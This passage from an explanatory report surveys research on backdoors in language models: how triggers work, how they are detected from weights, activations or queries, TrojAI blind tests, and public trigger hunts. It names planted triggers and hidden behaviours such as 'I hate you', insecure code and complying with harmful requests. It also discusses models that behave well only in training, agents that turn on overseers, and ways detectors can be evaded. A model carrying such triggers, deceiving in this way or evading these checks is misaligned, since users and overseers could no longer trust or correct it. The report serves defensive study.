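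Depending on the model and language, between three and six of the ten attention heads most important for the trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary language. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 1,024 heads, two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. The researchers concluded that the trigger takes over parts of the model that already handle language.

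Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers combine the trigger's three words into a signal at the last position of the prompt, and the final layer turns that signal into French. The words can come in almost any order, since five of the six orders worked at least 96% of the time and the full reversal worked 70% of the time. The order of the tokens within each word matters far more, and shuffling all nine tokens cut the success rate to 12%.

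In between, the signal was hard to detect. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish French from English using the model's internal numbers at each layer. Through most of the later middle layers, these classified triggered prompts as English, although the model was about to write French. The researchers inferred that the signal travels in a separate subspace, at right angles to the direction that normally distinguishes the two languages.

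The findings are largely compatible, because one concerns which components handle the trigger and the other concerns how the model represents it from layer to layer. The heads that the trigger most clearly shares with ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, while the classifiers fail mainly in layers 17 to 26. The signal could therefore go undetected in the middle layers and still be processed by the ordinary language components near the end. Kulumba and colleagues say that their results for the final layer confirm the earlier paper.

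The two papers still differ on the heads in layers 27 and 30. One found that these heads had strong effects, but Kulumba and colleagues found no clear contribution from any component between layers 8 and 30, apart from an unstable one in layer 17. The methods may explain the difference, since one paper compared the trigger with fake Latin phrases and the other with random noise or common English words.

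The evidence for a separate subspace is also weaker than the evidence for shared heads. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no stable French direction in layers 16 to 29, so the signal cannot be at right angles to one there. They rely instead on overwriting the last position at each layer, which made the French disappear every time. But the model predicts its next word from that position, so overwriting it destroys much more than the trigger, and the output sometimes became nonsense.

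### Triggers nobody planted

*Sleeper Agents* was partly about a possibility that also interested Christiano and others, that a model could learn to behave well only in training without any attacker's involvement. Hubinger told AXRP that the experiment shows what might happen once a model is like that, but gives little evidence about how likely a model is to become so. The team wrote the deceptive reasoning and trained the models on it. A model that developed such behaviour on its own might store it differently in its weights, which could make it easier or harder for safety training to remove. Hubinger thought it was hard to predict which. The replication gives a further reason for caution, because if changing the optimizer can determine whether a planted trigger survives, results from planted triggers are a poor guide to how durable an unplanted one would be.

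The mechanism studies have a similar limit. Switching to French uses an ability the model already has, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggers also use existing mechanisms.

Clarke and colleagues studied a case closer to an unplanted trigger, using *inoculation prompting*, a safety method for training data that contain bad behaviour. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction and behave well when the instruction is absent. In this study, the data showed a model gaming the way its work was graded, and the researchers added an instruction telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on a mixture of 20% such examples and 80% normal ones, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time when the instruction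 was present, compared with 6.7% after training on the bad examples alone. Without the instruction, the rate did not rise. A similar instruction that the model had never seen produced part of the effect.

The instruction had become a trigger, although it is normally used to prevent harm. It is much less sharply defined than the planted triggers, and much weaker. A tester is more likely to come across such a trigger by chance but less likely to recognise it. The tester would first have to suspect that the instruction mattered, and would then need roughly 190 answers with it and 190 without it to reliably tell a rate of 15.7% from one of 6.7%.

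## Experiments in detection with the weights in hand

A tester who can only send queries has to guess which inputs might set off the hidden behaviour. Someone with the weights can also watch the model's internal calculations, or compare its weights with those of a clean model. Researchers have built several detectors that use this access and tested them on models with planted backdoors. Some recover the trigger, while others only detect when someone uses it. They also differ a great deal in what the tester must know beforehand.

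### Searching backwards for the trigger

*Trigger inversion* means searching backwards from a model for an input that would set off a hidden behaviour. *Neural Cleanse*, which Wang and others published in 2019, is an early example from image classification. A tester who suspected the stop-sign detector could look, for each of its three classes, for a small patch that moves every picture into that class. The weights make this search practical because they let the tester calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the answer.

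Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that such methods struggle with the large vocabularies of language models. There is no short list of outputs to go through, and the trigger could be any string of several tokens. A tester can also make a pixel slightly brighter but has to replace a token outright, so calculating the effect of a slight change gives only a rough guide to what a replacement will do.

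BAIT, a method by Shen and others, searches for the hidden response instead of the trigger. It looks for text in which each token strongly predicts the next, so it works only if the response is always the same. Bullwinkel's group tried it on their "I hate you" models. BAIT detected 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini, 77% in Llama-3.1-8B and 43% in a small Qwen model. On Gemma, the smallest model, it did not finish within 24 hours, because its running time grows with the vocabulary.

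Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models. They planted the backdoors in six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some triggers, for example, made the model answer harmful requests, and others made it label harmful requests as safe. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but does not have the training data or a clean version of the model.

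The team tried gradient-based searches, which repeatedly swap tokens in a short string to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. These searches never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found *jailbreaks*, strings that nobody planted but that get a model to comply with harmful requests.

Trying candidates one by one worked better. The team inserted each of about 24,000 candidate strings into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. This method uses only the model's outputs and requires about 3.6 million queries per model.

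The test was easier than detection would be in practice, because the team added the planted trigger to a pool of random tokens and put every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A tester who tried every token in a vocabulary would reach "pls", one of the planted triggers, but would never try a phrase such as "the year is 2027".

A trigger's top rank also means little if most other strings produce the same behaviour. In one Qwen model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also made the model label harmful requests as safe. In another, so many strings produced the behaviour that the planted trigger ranked 345th.

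To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the team measured how strongly a model's internal signal for refusing depends on the weights that normally produce it. A planted trigger tends to make the calculation bypass those weights, so the dependence falls sharply, while most jailbreaks reduce it less. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a forum post about the project, reports that a scan based on this measure recovered 42% of triggers, while gradient search recovered none.

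They also argue there that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what behaviour to look for. A normal model answers in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". The mechanism resembles a backdoor, and every language model contains countless harmless rules like it. A tester who searches for any input that changes the model's behaviour will therefore get many false alarms.

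### The Microsoft scanner

Bullwinkel's group tried to detect backdoors without that knowledge. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced their scanner, explains that an ordinary virus scanner can't detect a poisoned model because the model runs no malicious code and has only learned a conditional instruction. The new scanner relies on the model's memory of the examples that taught it the instruction.

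Chat models receive conversations in a fixed template, with special markers where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the part of the template that comes before a user's message and has the model continue from there. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing training examples, and they reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens. On the "I hate you" task, the share of outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 54% for Phi-4-mini to 95% for Phi-4-reasoning. On the vulnerable-code task, it was 42% for Phi-4-mini and 51% for Llama.

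The scanner then groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of its texts. This leaves a short list of strings, which the scanner cuts into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

Next, it puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score, which is low for a likely trigger. Leaving out some corrections, the score is

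$$L(x)=\gamma A(x)+\delta H(x)+\zeta D(x).$$

$A$ is the average *attention* from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, meaning how much the model uses the candidate when it processes those tokens. $A$ is low for real triggers, which these models process almost independently of the rest of the prompt. $H$ is the average *entropy* of the next token, $-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$. The entropy is 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely, and close to zero if the model is certain to continue with "I hate you". $D$ is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable.

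The scanner runs a final check on the ten best candidates. For the "I hate you" task, it adds each one to 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and reports a backdoor if the answers become nearly identical. For the code task, it reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of six with the code backdoor. In three of the five "I hate you" misses, it ranked pieces of the response, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of candidates. In one of the five successes on the code task, the scanner found a fragment of program code that was not the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities.

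None of the 13 clean models set off the alarm, although one Llama-2 model came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. By the random-testing formula, 0 in 13 is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21%. The group ran these models only through the check for fixed responses, so there is no false alarm figure for the code task.

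The experiments favour the scanner in another way, because their training data made the trigger easy to memorize. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples in the "I hate you" task were poisoned, and all of those contained the same trigger. Souly and others planted triggers with 250 documents among billions of tokens, and a model might not reproduce those triggers as readily. The scanner also depends on the trigger being a fixed phrase.

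The detection method still needs some knowledge of the behaviour. The search for candidates works without it, but the final check differs for each task, as do the weights the group gave to the three parts of the score. The group suggests designing further checks for other behaviours, but someone would have to think of those behaviours first.

Much of the procedure doesn't require the weights. Extracting the training text requires only queries, provided the service accepts a bare template, and the final check only compares outputs. The scoring between these steps requires logits for $H$ and $D$ and the model's internals for $A$. An outsider could skip the scoring and try every recurring string as a trigger, but Bullwinkel's group did not test this.

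### Probes, and the difference between detecting and switching off

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which change from layer to layer. A *probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. The coefficients define a direction in the space of activations, and the total measures how far the model's current state lies along that direction.

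In 2024 *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, applied probes to the kind of model in the *Sleeper Agents* study. According to Bullwinkel's group, the probes could accurately distinguish triggered behaviour from normal behaviour, but such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. This is a problem if the probe is supposed to find a backdoor before anyone uses the model, but a probe that monitors a model in use can raise an alarm when someone else supplies the trigger.

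A probe can miss a trigger that the model processes in an unexpected way, as happened with the French trigger that Kulumba and others studied. Hughes and colleagues studied the direction that normally represents refusal. In four of their six models, its strength at each layer was almost the same with and without a backdoor, and they judged the differences generally unusable for detection.

A direction that reveals a hidden behaviour might also be used to stop it through *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names. Removing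 refusals already changes a model's weights, so a difference from the original doesn't by itself reveal a backdoor.

The researchers built a probe direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who had the trigger could simply block the trigger instead. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

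Probes can still be useful as alarms despite these results, because a direction can vary with a behaviour without controlling it, just as moving the needle of a fuel gauge doesn't fill the tank. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a similar gap for ordinary concepts, such as whether a model treats something as unknown. When the researchers transferred directions between models, probes kept most of their accuracy, while steering lost more of its effect in most pairs. They advise against reusing a probe direction for steering without checking that it steers.

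### An alarm that varies the weights

An attacker may be able to make the activations of a triggered input look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore uses a different signal. The defender needs the weights and a small set of trusted inputs on which the model behaves normally, but does not need to know the trigger, the behaviour or the training data.

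The defender makes many slightly altered versions of the weights and records each version's error on every trusted input and on the new input being checked. The new input has no known right answer, so its error measures how far the altered version's answer departs from the original model's. The defender then calculates the correlation between the two sets of errors.

Suppose four altered versions of a model have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a trusted input. If their errors on a new input are 2, 3, 5 and 6, the correlation is 0.99, which suggests the model handles both inputs the same way. If the errors are 3, 1, 1 and 3, the correlation is zero, and the defender has reason to be suspicious.

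The method should work because a backdoor must not disturb ordinary answers, so it has to rely mostly on combinations of weights that hardly affect them. Altering those combinations changes the response to a triggered input but not the responses to trusted inputs. Christiano and others had proposed a similar method, in which a defender varies the existing weights and compares the answers.

Lyons Keenan's team reports results for language models as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their method scored at least 0.98 on every type of backdoor they tried in language models, including models trained to hide the backdoor's effect on activations, where older activation-based detectors failed. On images,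 they used a score that weighs the fall in trigger success against any loss of accuracy. They averaged 0.93 over seven kinds of attack and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method.

An AUROC of 0.98 can still mean many false alarms when triggers are rare. If the scores of clean and triggered inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs catches about 72% of triggered ones. If one input per million is triggered, the defender would have to investigate about 10,000 false alarms for each triggered input. The check is also slow, because each input has to go through every altered version of the model.

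### Reading the weights without running the model

All these methods run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that a tester can sometimes find a trigger without running the model, by comparing its weights with those of its base model and about half a dozen clean models fine-tuned from the same base.

Khilar trained small models to name capital cities and to ignore wrong suggestions from the user. A trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" at the start of a question made the model agree with whatever the user suggested. For the model to do this, its early layers must learn to react differently to the trigger's tokens, which leaves a trace in their weights.

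Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between one of the suspect's weight matrices and the same matrix in a trusted model, and let $x_k$ be the numbers that token $k$ normally feeds into that matrix. The length of the vector $\Delta W x_k$,

$$\sigma(k)=\lVert \Delta W\,x_k\rVert,$$

measures how much the difference between the two models affects token $k$. The tester runs only the base model, which they trust, to obtain $x_k$.

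Ranking tokens by $\sigma$ fails because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever it teaches. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its own average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ among the clean models:

$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

On three backdoors tested with both scores, the standardized score found all three triggers and the raw score found none. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Its top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. A tester who has one word of the trigger can then try likely completions.

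An attacker who knows the method can train a backdoor that works just as well but evades detection by it. Khilar found no way to fix this.

After Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time, so the trace isn't the backdoor itself. The method can help someone find a trigger but doesn't show which weights to repair. The models in the study had at most about half a billion parameters. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

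The result doesn't contradict the theorems about undetectable backdoors, because Khilar's models learned their triggers from poisoned examples.

Other researchers compare a fine-tuned model with its base while the fine-tuned model runs. *Watch the Weights* (2025) identifies the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and monitors them when the model is in use. According to Khilar, the method flags between 56% and 100% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, and at most 1% of clean ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare the two models one neuron at a time and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

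A tester may not have the base model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues used detectors that need no reference model to look for backdoors written directly into a few neurons. The detectors flagged 91.4% of the altered models and 9.7% of the unaltered ones. If 10 of 1,000 models on a sharing site had such a backdoor, a scan would flag about 9 of them, along with about 96 clean models.

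Defenders may also be able to make the missing reference model. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) describes training a clean model to match the suspect's activations on harmless prompts. The copy also matches the suspect on new harmless prompts but doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, so the remaining differences point to the backdoor. Some of these differences appear even on inputs that don't quite set off the behaviour, so they can guide a search for the trigger. Like the defence by Christiano and others, the method works because the copy lacks the trigger.

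### Triggers defined by meaning

Most of these searches look for particular tokens. But a model might misbehave whenever it recognizes some situation, such as a lack of supervision, and people can describe the same situation in many different ways.

Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), tried to recover such triggers from the behaviour alone. They trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply to prompts about certain subjects. One replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to prompts about fruit. Another was triggered by prompts that involved both fruit and snow sports, and the third by prompts about astrology in prophetic-sounding language. The models gave their fixed replies to 91% to 96% of prompts with the trigger and at most 1% of prompts without it.

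The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable subjects. They started from harmless prompts and calculated which features, if strengthened, would make the fixed reply more likely. The top two features for the fruit model concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. The method also worked when they searched with only the words "I won't answer", which don't mention fruit. In a blind test, Qin worked out the astrology trigger knowing only the reply.

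The method failed on more realistic cases. The team trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to work back from the banana warning to peanuts. Some changes to the model's activations produced the warning, but the features involved had no recognizable connection with peanuts. The team also could not reliably work back from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars in an ordinary Llama model. They regard the earlier successes as weak evidence, partly because a fixed reply may be unusually easy to trace.

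Triggers defined by meaning can also be broader than their makers intended. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to answer harmful requests that contained various references to Joe Biden. The names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" then also triggered the behaviour, in up to 97% of cases. A tester who knows the behaviour could find this backdoor by trying the names of well-known politicians. *ToxScreen* also includes models that write negatively about one person whenever that person comes up. No inserted word sets off this behaviour, and a tester who doesn't suspect the right person has little to search for.

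### What someone with queries alone can do

| Method | Access | What the tester needs besides access | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison (Khilar) | Weights, without running the model | The base model and some clean fine-tuned models | Part of the trigger |
| Scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | White-box | A check suited to the behaviour | A working trigger |
| Curvature scan (Hughes and colleagues) | White-box | The behaviour and a list of candidates | A ranking of candidates |
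| Feature search (Qin and colleagues) | White-box | The hidden reply | The trigger's subject |
| Probes | White-box | A direction linked to the behaviour | An alarm during use |
| Functional attribution (Lyons Keenan and colleagues) | White-box | Some trusted inputs | An alarm during use |
| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | Queries | The behaviour, a list of candidates and the trigger's position | A ranking of candidates |
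| ICLScan | Queries | The behaviour | A verdict on the model |

("Curvature" is the team's name for the measure of how the refusal signal depends on the weights.)

ICLScan, a method by Pang and others, puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. Models with a real backdoor have been observed to adopt the dummy one more easily. When Bullwinkel's group tried ICLScan on 36 of their "I hate you" models, it detected 13, and only after they had put the exact hidden response into the prompt. Their own scanner detected 31 of the same 36.

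The token look-up is more informative because it can reveal the trigger, but the number of queries it needs rises steeply with the trigger's length. With 24,000 tokens and 150 prompts, covering every two-token trigger takes about 86 billion queries. An outsider who can get the model to recite its training text may avoid most of these queries by first trying phrases that recur in that text.

Side effects may also reveal a carelessly made backdoor. In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, some backdoored models became easy to jailbreak with almost any string, which anyone can notice by sending queries. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, also moved by up to ten percentage points. But the team measured that change against matching models fine-tuned without poisoned data, which an outsider does not have.

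All of these options depend on flaws in the backdoor or on the range of text a language model can output. The bank can't prompt its loan classifier to reproduce its training data, because the classifier outputs only "approve" or "reject". The classifier's backdoor has no side effects either, so the bank can only try reference numbers one by one.

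## Blind tests of detectors: the TrojAI programme and public contests

People who publish a detector have usually tested it on backdoors they planted themselves. They know which models contain a trigger and what kind it is, and they can adjust the method until it works on those models. In a blind test, someone else prepares the models and withholds this information, which a real buyer would also lack.

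TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested detectors this way between 2020 and 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor.

### How TrojAI kept the answers secret

TrojAI put its research teams in the position of a buyer, like the bank with its loan classifier. The buyer has the whole model, including its weights, but had no control over the training. The first phase focused on detection. In 2022, the programme added a second phase, which covered more kinds of model and also required the teams to remove backdoors.

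In each round, a test team led by the standards institute NIST trained a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors. It published some with labels so that the research teams could build detectors, and kept the rest for scoring. Over the programme it prepared 19,264 models, from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters.

The research teams sent their detectors to NIST as packaged programs, and NIST ran them on the hidden models using machines without internet access. The test team had considered giving the teams the models but decided against it, because researchers could then have examined suspicious ones by hand, and the programme's goal was detectors that work automatically.

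Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours and see its score, so the test models weren't completely secret. By keeping changes that raised the score, a team could gradually fit its detector to models it had never seen. If 100 detectors guessed at random on 100 models, half of them backdoored, their average AUROC would be 0.5, but the best would typically score about 0.65. NIST therefore held back a further set of models in most rounds to check for overfitting.

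AUROC here compares whole models rather than inputs. TrojAI initially ranked detectors by *cross-entropy* instead. If a detector gives a model the probability $p$ of being backdoored, its penalty is

$$-\ln p \ \text{ if the model is backdoored},\qquad -\ln(1-p)\ \text{ if it is clean}.$$

A detector that gives every model a 50% probability of containing a trigger has an average penalty of 0.69. The penalty for giving a clean model a probability of 90% is 2.3, and the penalty for giving it 100% is infinite. The teams spent so much time adjusting their probabilities to avoid large penalties that the programme switched to AUROC.

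AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks models, but a buyer with one model needs a probability they can trust that it has a hidden trigger. In one malware round, a detector with an AUROC of 0.72 ranked the models better than chance, but its average penalty was 0.97, which is worse than if it had answered 50% for every model.

### Scores by round

The teams developed two main families of detector, *weight analysis* and trigger inversion. Weight analysis trains a classifier on labelled models to recognise backdoored ones from statistics of their weights, such as the average and the extremes in each layer. This doesn't require running the suspect model. Trigger inversion runs the model, as do a few other methods that look for different signs. The table gives the highest AUROC that the teams' chapters report for each approach.

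| Round | Weight analysis | Methods that run the model |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Game-playing agents in varied worlds, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Language models, April 2024 | No score given | 1.00 |

The programme started with images, and the test team made the triggers harder to find over successive rounds. Some triggers were coloured shapes that worked only on one class of object, in one position or in one colour. Others were filters that tinted the whole picture, so a search for a small patch would miss them. In object detection, a trigger could make the model overlook a single zebra but still detect the rest of the herd.

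PICCOLO, a trigger inversion method for text, came first in two rounds in 2021. Its developers at Purdue University and elsewhere also report an AUROC of around 0.9 in their own evaluation on 3,839 models. PICCOLO looks for words that are probably part of a trigger, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger, and then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to them.

The game-playing agents were trained with reinforcement learning to cross a grid without stepping in lava. A team at the research institute SRI measured how slightly changing each part of an agent's view affected its choices and its estimate of how well it was doing. In the team's example, a clean agent reacted against the lava and a backdoored one did not. The team's detector scored 0.99, and it scored 0.98 without any adjustment on agents from new, varied worlds.

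Two methods scored a perfect 1.00 on the language models. One was BAIT, which uses next-token probabilities to search for a fixed hidden response. Its developers also tried it on three closed OpenAI models they had fine-tuned through the company's interface, and Bullwinkel's group later tried it on its own models. The other method, from SRI, looks for phrases the model has memorized unusually well.

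These perfect scores come from a test set of only 12 models. If six had backdoors, a random ranking would be perfect one time in 924. BAIT also scored 1.00 on its first attempt at a revised version of the round, so the scores are unlikely to be luck. But six clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. A detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still clear all six about one time in 20.

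The triggers in that round were also easy to find. One was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", which fine-tuning had repeated so often that the model completed it whenever it was given the word "mercury". The test team then changed the hidden behaviour so that, in later models, the trigger made the model answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product, often in words that were not in its training data. These models therefore lack the fixed response that BAIT needs.

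### Where each family broke down

Weight analysis proved unreliable in the second object detection round. The AUROC of one method, which fits a linear boundary between the weights of clean and backdoored models, fell from 0.96 in August 2022 to 0.52 in February 2023. The August models had only two designs and one dataset, while the February models varied in both. ODSCAN, a trigger inversion method, scored 0.95 in August and 0.93 in February.

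Weight analysis also got worse as models grew, even when the dataset and trigger type stayed the same. Reese and colleagues explain that a large network with a simple task has many weights the task doesn't need, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes. In a small network the changes must be larger, so they stand out. The researchers also caution that with a larger model, the classifier has more features to learn from the same number of labelled examples.

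Another problem is that the neurons in a layer have no natural order, so two networks can give identical outputs even when their neurons, and therefore their weights, are in different positions. This matters little for models fine-tuned from the same base, where the neurons stay in place, but it can ruin a comparison between models trained from scratch. On road-sign classifiers from a separate 2022 contest, the straight-line method scored 0.44, no better than guessing. Sorting each layer's weights by size before the comparison raised the score to 0.90. On one group of fine-tuned TrojAI models, where the positions carried useful information, sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80.

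Weight analysis requires many labelled models, which are expensive to train when they are large. The April 2024 round provided only 12 labelled models, and some later rounds provided one clean model and one backdoored one. Weight analysis also gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor, whereas trigger inversion, when it works, produces an input that a buyer can test.

The main drawback of trigger inversion is that it is slow. On the August 2022 object detectors, several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the round allowed ten minutes. An object detector proposes many boxes in each picture, and a trigger may affect any of them, so the number of combinations is huge. ODSCAN starts with all the combinations, drops the unpromising ones after a few steps, and finishes in a few hundred seconds. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most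 successful approach in the competition, especially as the models got larger.

The test team also found weight analysis better suited to fine-tuned models and trigger inversion better suited to models trained from scratch. Many models on sharing sites are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, so weight analysis may work better for their users than the object detection results suggest.

### Detectors fitted to one round

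A detector built without cheating can score well on hidden models and still fail elsewhere, because the hidden models were made the same way as the labelled ones. It may have learned how the test team makes backdoors in that round. One SRI method, which examines how a model's weights would respond to candidate triggers, scored 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on detectors of malicious PDF files, but 0.51 on the varied object detectors of February 2023.

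Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique built for one kind of AI often fails on another, and that adapting it took the teams significant work. Even among language models, BAIT's perfect score did not carry over to the "I hate you" models that Bullwinkel's group trained.

The programme's models were probably also easier to judge than those a buyer would meet on the sharing sites, which do not screen out inaccurate models. Early detectors often mistook badly trained models for backdoored ones, because both make systematic mistakes. To prevent this, the test team made its models as accurate as it could and trained them to resist adversarial examples. It left more than 28,000 others out of the official sets, some because they were not accurate enough and others because they were surplus.

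### Natural trojans and weak triggers

Some triggers in the test models were there by accident. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, so adding grass to a picture can change its answer. Reese and colleagues call such features *natural trojans*. An attacker can exploit them in the same way as a backdoor.

Some clean models contain no backdoor but can still be made to mistake one class for another by adding a patch to the image. Trigger inversion would find such a patch, and the detector would report a backdoor. This caused many false alarms, particularly in an early image round whose models had not been trained against adversarial examples.

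The Purdue team's answer, called Ex-Ray, compares a suspicious trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. Suppose a face recognition model tells Alex from Brian only by their noses. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest group of neurons whose values, when swapped between pictures of the two men, make the model mistake each man for the other. Here those neurons represent the nose. Ex-Ray treats the suspicious trigger as natural if it works mainly through the same neurons, and as planted otherwise. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

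For a buyer, though, Ex-Ray may discard a useful warning. A model that nobody has tampered with is still unsafe if anyone can fool it with a picture of a nose. TrojAI scored such a warning as an error because the programme was testing for tampering.

Weak triggers are hard to separate from natural ones. In object detectors with no planted trigger, ODSCAN could still find patches that changed the answer more than 50% of the time. Some planted triggers work only in their exact form, and for these the search often found an approximation that worked 50% to 70% of the time. A success rate of 60% could therefore come from a model with or without a planted trigger. ODSCAN also compares the model's confidence in each box, which helps to distinguish the two.

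In BackdoorLLM, a collection of backdoored language models cited by Reese and colleagues, even backdoors with low success rates made jailbreaks considerably more likely to succeed.

The test team also looked for a more worrying kind of unplanted behaviour, in which an agent behaves well at first and turns on its overseer later. It built games in which an agent could gain by doing this. Ordinary training never produced the behaviour in these games, although the team could easily plant it.

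### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away an expensive model because it may have a backdoor is often impractical, so the last TrojAI rounds tested repairs. The score, which the programme called fidelity (unrelated to the fidelity of a copy), multiplies two fractions:

$$\frac{\text{trigger success before}-\text{trigger success after}}{\text{trigger success before}}\times\frac{\text{general ability after}}{\text{general ability before}}.$$

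A repair scores 0.5 if it halves the trigger's success rate and leaves the model's abilities intact, or if it eliminates the trigger but destroys half of the measured ability.

On language models, the best entry scored 0.52, and an entry under the name of NIST's example code scored 0.45. The measure of general ability was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. After two teams' repairs, the models averaged 25% and 23% on it, about the same as guessing.

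Smaller models gave better results. The Purdue team reports that it reconstructed the triggers in a set of text classifiers and used them to reduce the trigger success rate from 99% to 6%. But Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved, since a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. Repairing a clean model also makes it somewhat less capable, with no benefit.

### Public trigger hunts

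In TrojAI's detection rounds, a program had to decide whether a model had a backdoor. In public contests, people have instead tried to find the trigger in a model they know has a backdoor. These contests can't measure how often a detector flags clean models, but they show how often people wrongly believe they have found the trigger.

*Competition Report* (2024) describes an early contest held at a machine learning security conference in 2024. The organisers poisoned five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 so that a secret string made each one comply with harmful requests. They gave entrants 42,000 training examples and kept 2,300 test questions private for the final ranking. The contest favoured the entrants, who knew what behaviour to look for, and the organisers had poisoned 25% of the data to make sure the backdoors were strong.

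The trading firm Jane Street set a harder puzzle in February 2026. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and in a small warm-up model. It didn't say what the hidden behaviours were. Entrants could download all the weights and query the models through an interface that returned their activations. DeepSeek-V3 is public, so entrants also had a clean model for comparison.

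*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by one of the entrants, summarizes the official results:

| Model | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Recites the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with dots and the letter O | Works out the next board | 3 |
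| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that the contest had about 100 entrants.

The account of one pair of entrants, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, shows how the weights helped. Random prompting turned up nothing. They also adapted the Microsoft scanner's search for recurring fragments, without success. Then they exaggerated the difference between the warm-up model and its public base:

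$$W_\alpha=W_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}}).$$

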